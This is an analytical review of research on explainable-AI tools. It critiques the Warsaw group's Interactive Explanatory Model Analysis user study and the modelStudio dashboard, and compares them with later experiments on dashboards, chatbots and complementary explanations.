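The first hypothesis concerns how accurately participants understood the model, but they were asked to judge whether its predictions were right. In the paper's example of a misclassification, a patient with a predicted probability of 0.6 did not develop kidney injury. Someone who understood exactly how the model reached 0.6 still couldn't know the outcome, because some patients with that score will develop the injury and others won't. A participant could also do fairly well by distrusting every score close to 0.5, without understanding anything about the variables. A more direct test of understanding would be to ask participants what the model would predict if the patient's creatinine were lower.

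Judging predictions is closer to the audit the authors had in mind, since a developer wants to find mistakes. They add that earlier studies also found this task difficult, and they think the difficulty makes their evaluation more robust. But mistakes were far more common in the questionnaire than they would be in a hospital. The model was wrong about half of the study's patients but only 10.4% of those in the full dataset. At that rate, 12 patients would have included only one or two errors, so the authors had good reason to add more.

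The result is still hard to apply in practice. Suppose auditors recognise right and wrong predictions equally well, with the 69% accuracy that participants reached on the third screen when they answered yes or no. Among 1,000 patients like those in the dataset, they would correctly reject about 72 of the 104 wrong predictions. They would also reject about 278 of the 896 right ones, so only about one rejection in five would be justified. At the first screen's 60% accuracy, about one in seven would be justified. The extra charts would therefore improve the audit, but most rejections would still be wrong.

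The second hypothesis has a similar problem. The authors say that rising confidence can also be viewed as rising trust in machine-learning models. But "Definitely no" counts towards confidence just as "Definitely yes" does, and a person who is certain that a prediction is wrong has not come to trust the model more.

The journal abstract uses the more cautious "may increase", but the results section still uses "increases" and omits the preprint's qualification "in this experimental setting". In the discussion, Baniecki and colleagues still write that the experiment confirmed the hypotheses. "May increase" is the better description, because the study had one group of mostly students, 12 selected patients and no separate control group. The authors call for a similar study with other groups, such as physicians, and with other paths through the grammar.

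## What does the paper recommend for practice, and do later studies support it?

Baniecki and colleagues recommend that explanation tools be interactive, customisable and automated. They also suggest sharing a tool's output as documentation, so that reviewers and other interested people can examine a model's reasoning. They didn't test this advice in their user study, where participants saw fixed screens. Other researchers have since run relevant experiments, with mixed results.

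### Four barriers and three traits

The authors give four reasons why explaining a complex model is hard to get into:

- Most explanation software requires programming skill.
- Analysts need to understand the mathematics of the model and of the explanation methods.
- They need domain knowledge to judge whether an explanation makes sense.
- They have to examine each model by hand, since every faulty model is faulty in its own way.

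An interactive tool responds at once when a user clicks on a chart to see more. A customisable one lets a developer and a doctor arrange the same explanations differently. An automated one makes it easy to recalculate everything after each change to the model, so developers can spend their time interpreting charts instead of producing them.

These traits help most with programming and manual work. They help less with the other two barriers, because a reader who doesn't know that a Partial Dependence profile is an average can misread it just as easily in a dashboard. Domain knowledge has to come from the reader, although a dashboard lets a doctor look at the model without a programmer's help. "The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis" claims only that the traits would overcome "some of the challenges".

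The documentation advice in The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis builds on Model Cards, a 2019 proposal for short reports on a model's performance and proper uses. The paper presents an interactive dashboard as a supplement to such a report.

### What modelStudio computes

*modelStudio* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2019) describes a first version of the tool with seven plots. Break-down, SHAP values and ceteris paribus explain a single prediction. Permutational importance, partial dependence and accumulated local effects describe the whole model, and a density plot shows how common a variable's values are. Users choose which plots to display and pick an instance from a drop-down list. Clicking a variable's bar in one plot shows that variable in the others, and hovering over a symbol shows a description of the plot.

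The linked plots keep later charts on the selected variable, which the grammar's rules don't do. The dashboard is otherwise looser than the grammar. Users can display the plots in any order, and they can put Break-down next to SHAP values, a pairing that the grammar excludes.

The output is a web page that anyone can save, share and open without a server. Readers don't need to program, but someone has to write a short R script that trains the model, prepares it for explanation and selects the instances. The package then calculates the explanations in advance, which can take some time. This limits what readers can explore. They can't enter a new patient, for example, because no model is running behind the page.

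Baniecki and colleagues compare modelStudio with seven other tools. They praise InterpretML for its fully customisable dashboard, which can compare many models, but note that it lacks automation. Google's What-If Tool, like modelStudio, has every feature on their checklist, but they consider its "sophisticated user interface" a barrier for non-technical users. They support this with their own experience and users' feedback, and report no usability test. The checklist also omits an advantage of the What-If Tool, which lets users edit an instance and see the new prediction.

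### The COVID-19 audit

The paper's medical example concerns the risk of death from COVID-19. In 2020, Yan and colleagues published an interpretable decision tree to support hospital decisions about patients with the disease. Baniecki and Biecek applied IEMA to a black-box model for the same problem, and produced a list of questions an analyst might ask and a public modelStudio dashboard. They say the dashboard could replace a standard decision tree, and that the grammar is useful for auditing other people's models.

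This demonstrates what an audit could look like. The paper reports no trial with doctors and does not compare decisions made using the dashboard with decisions made using the tree. Such a comparison would matter because a doctor can follow an interpretable tree from start to finish, but has to combine several charts when using the dashboard. The extra effort would be worthwhile only if the black-box model predicted better or the charts helped doctors catch mistakes.

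### Dashboards and chatbots both led to over-reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, each listing eleven facts such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI system's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

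The researchers divided participants into five groups. The control group received the advice without explanations. The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation in separate tabs:

- a Partial Dependence profile;
- a SHAP attribution;
- a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction;
- the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction;
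- a what-if tool for editing the application.

Three more groups got the same explanations through chatbots. The first chatbot offered a menu of questions, and the second also related its answers to the facts the participant had relied on. The third accepted free-text questions and used GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to the advice after disagreeing | Corrected a wrong answer when the advice was right | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Average time |
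|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 31% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 57% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 58% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Menu chatbot with feedback | 64% | 57% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 57% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

All four interfaces made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People with explanations were significantly worse at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, and the language-model group did significantly worse than the dashboard group. Only the menu chatbot significantly improved people's ability to correct their own mistakes. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups (p = 0.059), and no group's average reached the 70% people would have scored by always taking the advice.

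He and colleagues write in their abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding than the dashboard, but their tests don't support this. They found no significant difference in how well participants thought they understood the system. As an objective measure, they compared the three facts each participant named as most important with the SHAP ranking, and the language-model group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. The effect on trust was also limited. Participants who used the dashboard or the menu chatbots found the AI more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the chatbots had no significant advantage over the dashboard.

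The researchers think the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. In an exploratory analysis, participants who reported more understanding and trust also tended to over-rely on the AI.

This is a problem for the Warsaw group's second hypothesis, in which rising confidence counts as a benefit. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has less reason to check it than someone who doubts it.

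The loan experiment doesn't directly test the Warsaw group's main claim, though, because its dashboard showed one explanation at a time and no group received just one kind. Participants were deciding whether to take advice, and over three quarters of them had no background in machine learning. An auditor looking for mistakes may be harder to persuade. The language-model group was also a follow-up, outside the preregistered plan.

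### Control helped less than guidance

Customisable tools give users more control, which may help them learn. But in many earlier comparisons of static and interactive explanations, people with the interactive version could also obtain more information, so the benefit may have come from that. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues removed this difference in information in a 2026 experiment with 64 students, reported in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

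The students spent 30 minutes studying counterfactuals for a random forest. Its variables were named only with letters, so outside knowledge didn't help. Everyone could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. The settings stayed fixed for one group, the software varied them at random for another, and the third group used sliders to control which variables were likely to change.

| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
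|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

In Kölmel and colleagues' study, students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they didn't understand the model any better and found the work more frustrating. With only about 21 people per group and high scores throughout, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result also concerns control over settings, because even the fixed group could choose which cases to explore. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that more customisable tools are better.

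Interaction worked better when it was with a human expert. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 people the output of three image classifiers that made identical predictions on five images. Participants had to choose which classifier would be most accurate on new images, using explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that mattered. Half then discussed the explanations with a human expert, whom they believed to be an AI system. The other half read about the explanations for 15 minutes.

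The conversations significantly improved people's choices, as well as their reported comprehension, acceptance and trust. Reading improved none of these and reduced acceptance. An expert can notice what someone has misunderstood and respond to it, which a dashboard can't do. The experiment therefore supports interactive explanation in general more than it supports dashboards.

### A second explanation can correct a misreading or reinforce it

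*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on combining explanations. The researchers first interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning about a model's decision on a credit card limit. Participants saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual and a set of Ceteris Paribus profiles (called individual conditional expectation curves in the paper).

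Participants generally read each chart correctly, but when a question went beyond the chart, they often made up an answer without noticing. All nine tried to judge each variable's importance from the size or shape of its Ceteris Paribus curve, which shows the effect of changing the variable rather than its contribution to the current prediction.

The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the answer to every question, but seeing them side by side didn't reliably correct the mistakes. One participant had ranked the variables from the curves, saw that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Others ignored charts that didn't fit what they already believed. Nine interviews are too few to tell how common this is, but they show that putting complementary charts side by side is sometimes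 not enough to correct a misreading.

In the experiment that followed, 316 people studied either attributions or Ceteris Paribus profiles for two applicants. One group saw only the chart, with a short note about what it shows. A second group also asked a chatbot questions, and it told them when a question couldn't be answered from the chart and why. For a third group, the chatbot also added another explanation that could be used to answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was that the chart didn't provide the information needed.

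| Questions answered correctly | Chart only | Chatbot explained limits | Chatbot also added an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Ceteris Paribus, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Attribution, six unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Ceteris Paribus, six unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The added explanation made a large difference. Extra time probably doesn't account for it, since the two chatbot groups took 15.7 and 16.2 minutes on average. The third group also did about as well as the second on the answerable questions, so people hadn't simply learned to say that they couldn't tell.

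This supports the idea of complementary explanations, but in a setting where the chatbot chose the second explanation to answer a question the person had just asked and explained why the first chart wasn't enough. Xuan and colleagues' experiment had no dashboard group and no group that received the second explanation without the warning about the first chart. They also measured whether people understood the limits of a chart, which is different from finding a model's mistakes.

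There is less evidence on whether people should see explanations in sequence or all at once. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, had 20 people analyse three explanations either one after another or together. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly (p = 0.38), but with ten people per group the study could have detected only a very large difference. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people understand a model.

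Any benefit depends on people reading the charts. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would drop out. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. Of those who received an attention test hidden inside an explanation, 87% missed it. However, the test was in an easy case where the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read closely, and the researchers concede that they hid it too well. Participants took about 46% less time over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Busy users may skip extra charts rather than be overloaded by them, as the Warsaw participants feared, especially when a wrong prediction matches their own first guess.

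### Choosing a chart that adds something

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes four principles that designers can use to choose a second explanation that fills a gap in the first. The table applies them to two pairings from the Warsaw user study, which Xuan and colleagues don't discuss.

| Principle | Break-down with Shapley values | Break-down with Ceteris Paribus |
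|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the second explanation provides new information | Little, since both divide up the same prediction | Shows what would happen if a variable changed |
| Granularity: it can give a broader or more detailed view | Same level of detail | More detail about one variable |
| Non-redundancy: it avoids repeating the first | Large overlap | Small overlap |
| Coherency: the two share enough context to fit together | Same patient and variables, but the numbers may conflict | Same patient, and a variable from the first chart |

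The researchers also express the trade-off as a formula. The information gained from a second explanation Y, after a first explanation X, is:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is how much of it the two explanations share. The gain is greatest when they share nothing, but the researchers advise against such pairs because people would struggle to connect the two explanations. They suggest estimating H from features such as an explanation's length, but they don't calculate it for any pair, so the formula is more useful for thinking about pairs of explanations than for scoring them. The researchers left tests with users for later work.

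By these principles, Shapley values are a poor complement to Break-down, but the earlier two-variable example shows an exception. The two methods give different attributions for the product model and the same ones for the additive model, so a difference between their charts is a sign that variables interact, which a single attribution doesn't reveal. But a reader has to know how both methods work to see this, and others might think the charts contradict each other.

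The user study's small gain from the screen with Shapley values fits this assessment but doesn't confirm it, because participants saw the screens in a fixed order.

### From justifying models to questioning them

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) gave complementary explanations a narrower purpose. They divide explainable AI into two cultures, BLUE XAI and RED XAI. The names come from computer security, where a red team looks for weaknesses in a system and a blue team defends it. BLUE XAI serves people such as patients and bank customers, and addresses trust, ethics and legal rights. RED XAI serves developers and researchers who want to explore a model, find its faults and fix them. Biecek and Samek argue that the field has neglected RED XAI.

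The first challenge they set for RED XAI is to build complementary explanations, which they illustrate with a figure adapted from the IEMA paper. They go beyond that paper by arguing that no closed catalogue of explanations will be enough, whereas the grammar has a fixed list of 17 methods. They also go beyond it by wanting analysts to compare different models that perform about equally well (the Rashomon effect in Breiman's original sense).

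The intended audience changed too. Baniecki and colleagues wanted dashboards that non-technical people could use, and linked confidence to trust. Biecek and Samek call it a fallacy that explanations need to increase users' trust, and think it wiser to design explanations for developers. The loan experiment partly supports this change, because its explanations led laypeople to follow bad advice. Developers may be more sceptical, but expertise doesn't fully protect them. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

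Biecek and Samek also reject the view that user studies are the ultimate test of an explanation method. They argue that end users don't need to evaluate an explanation that only developers will see, and that results from inexperienced medical students may not hold for expert radiologists. The same concern applies to the Warsaw group's own study, whose participants were mostly students. Biecek and Samek would instead judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended users. For complementary explanations in RED XAI, the measure could be the number of faults developers find and fix. They don't report any such measurements, which would still require a study of developers at work.
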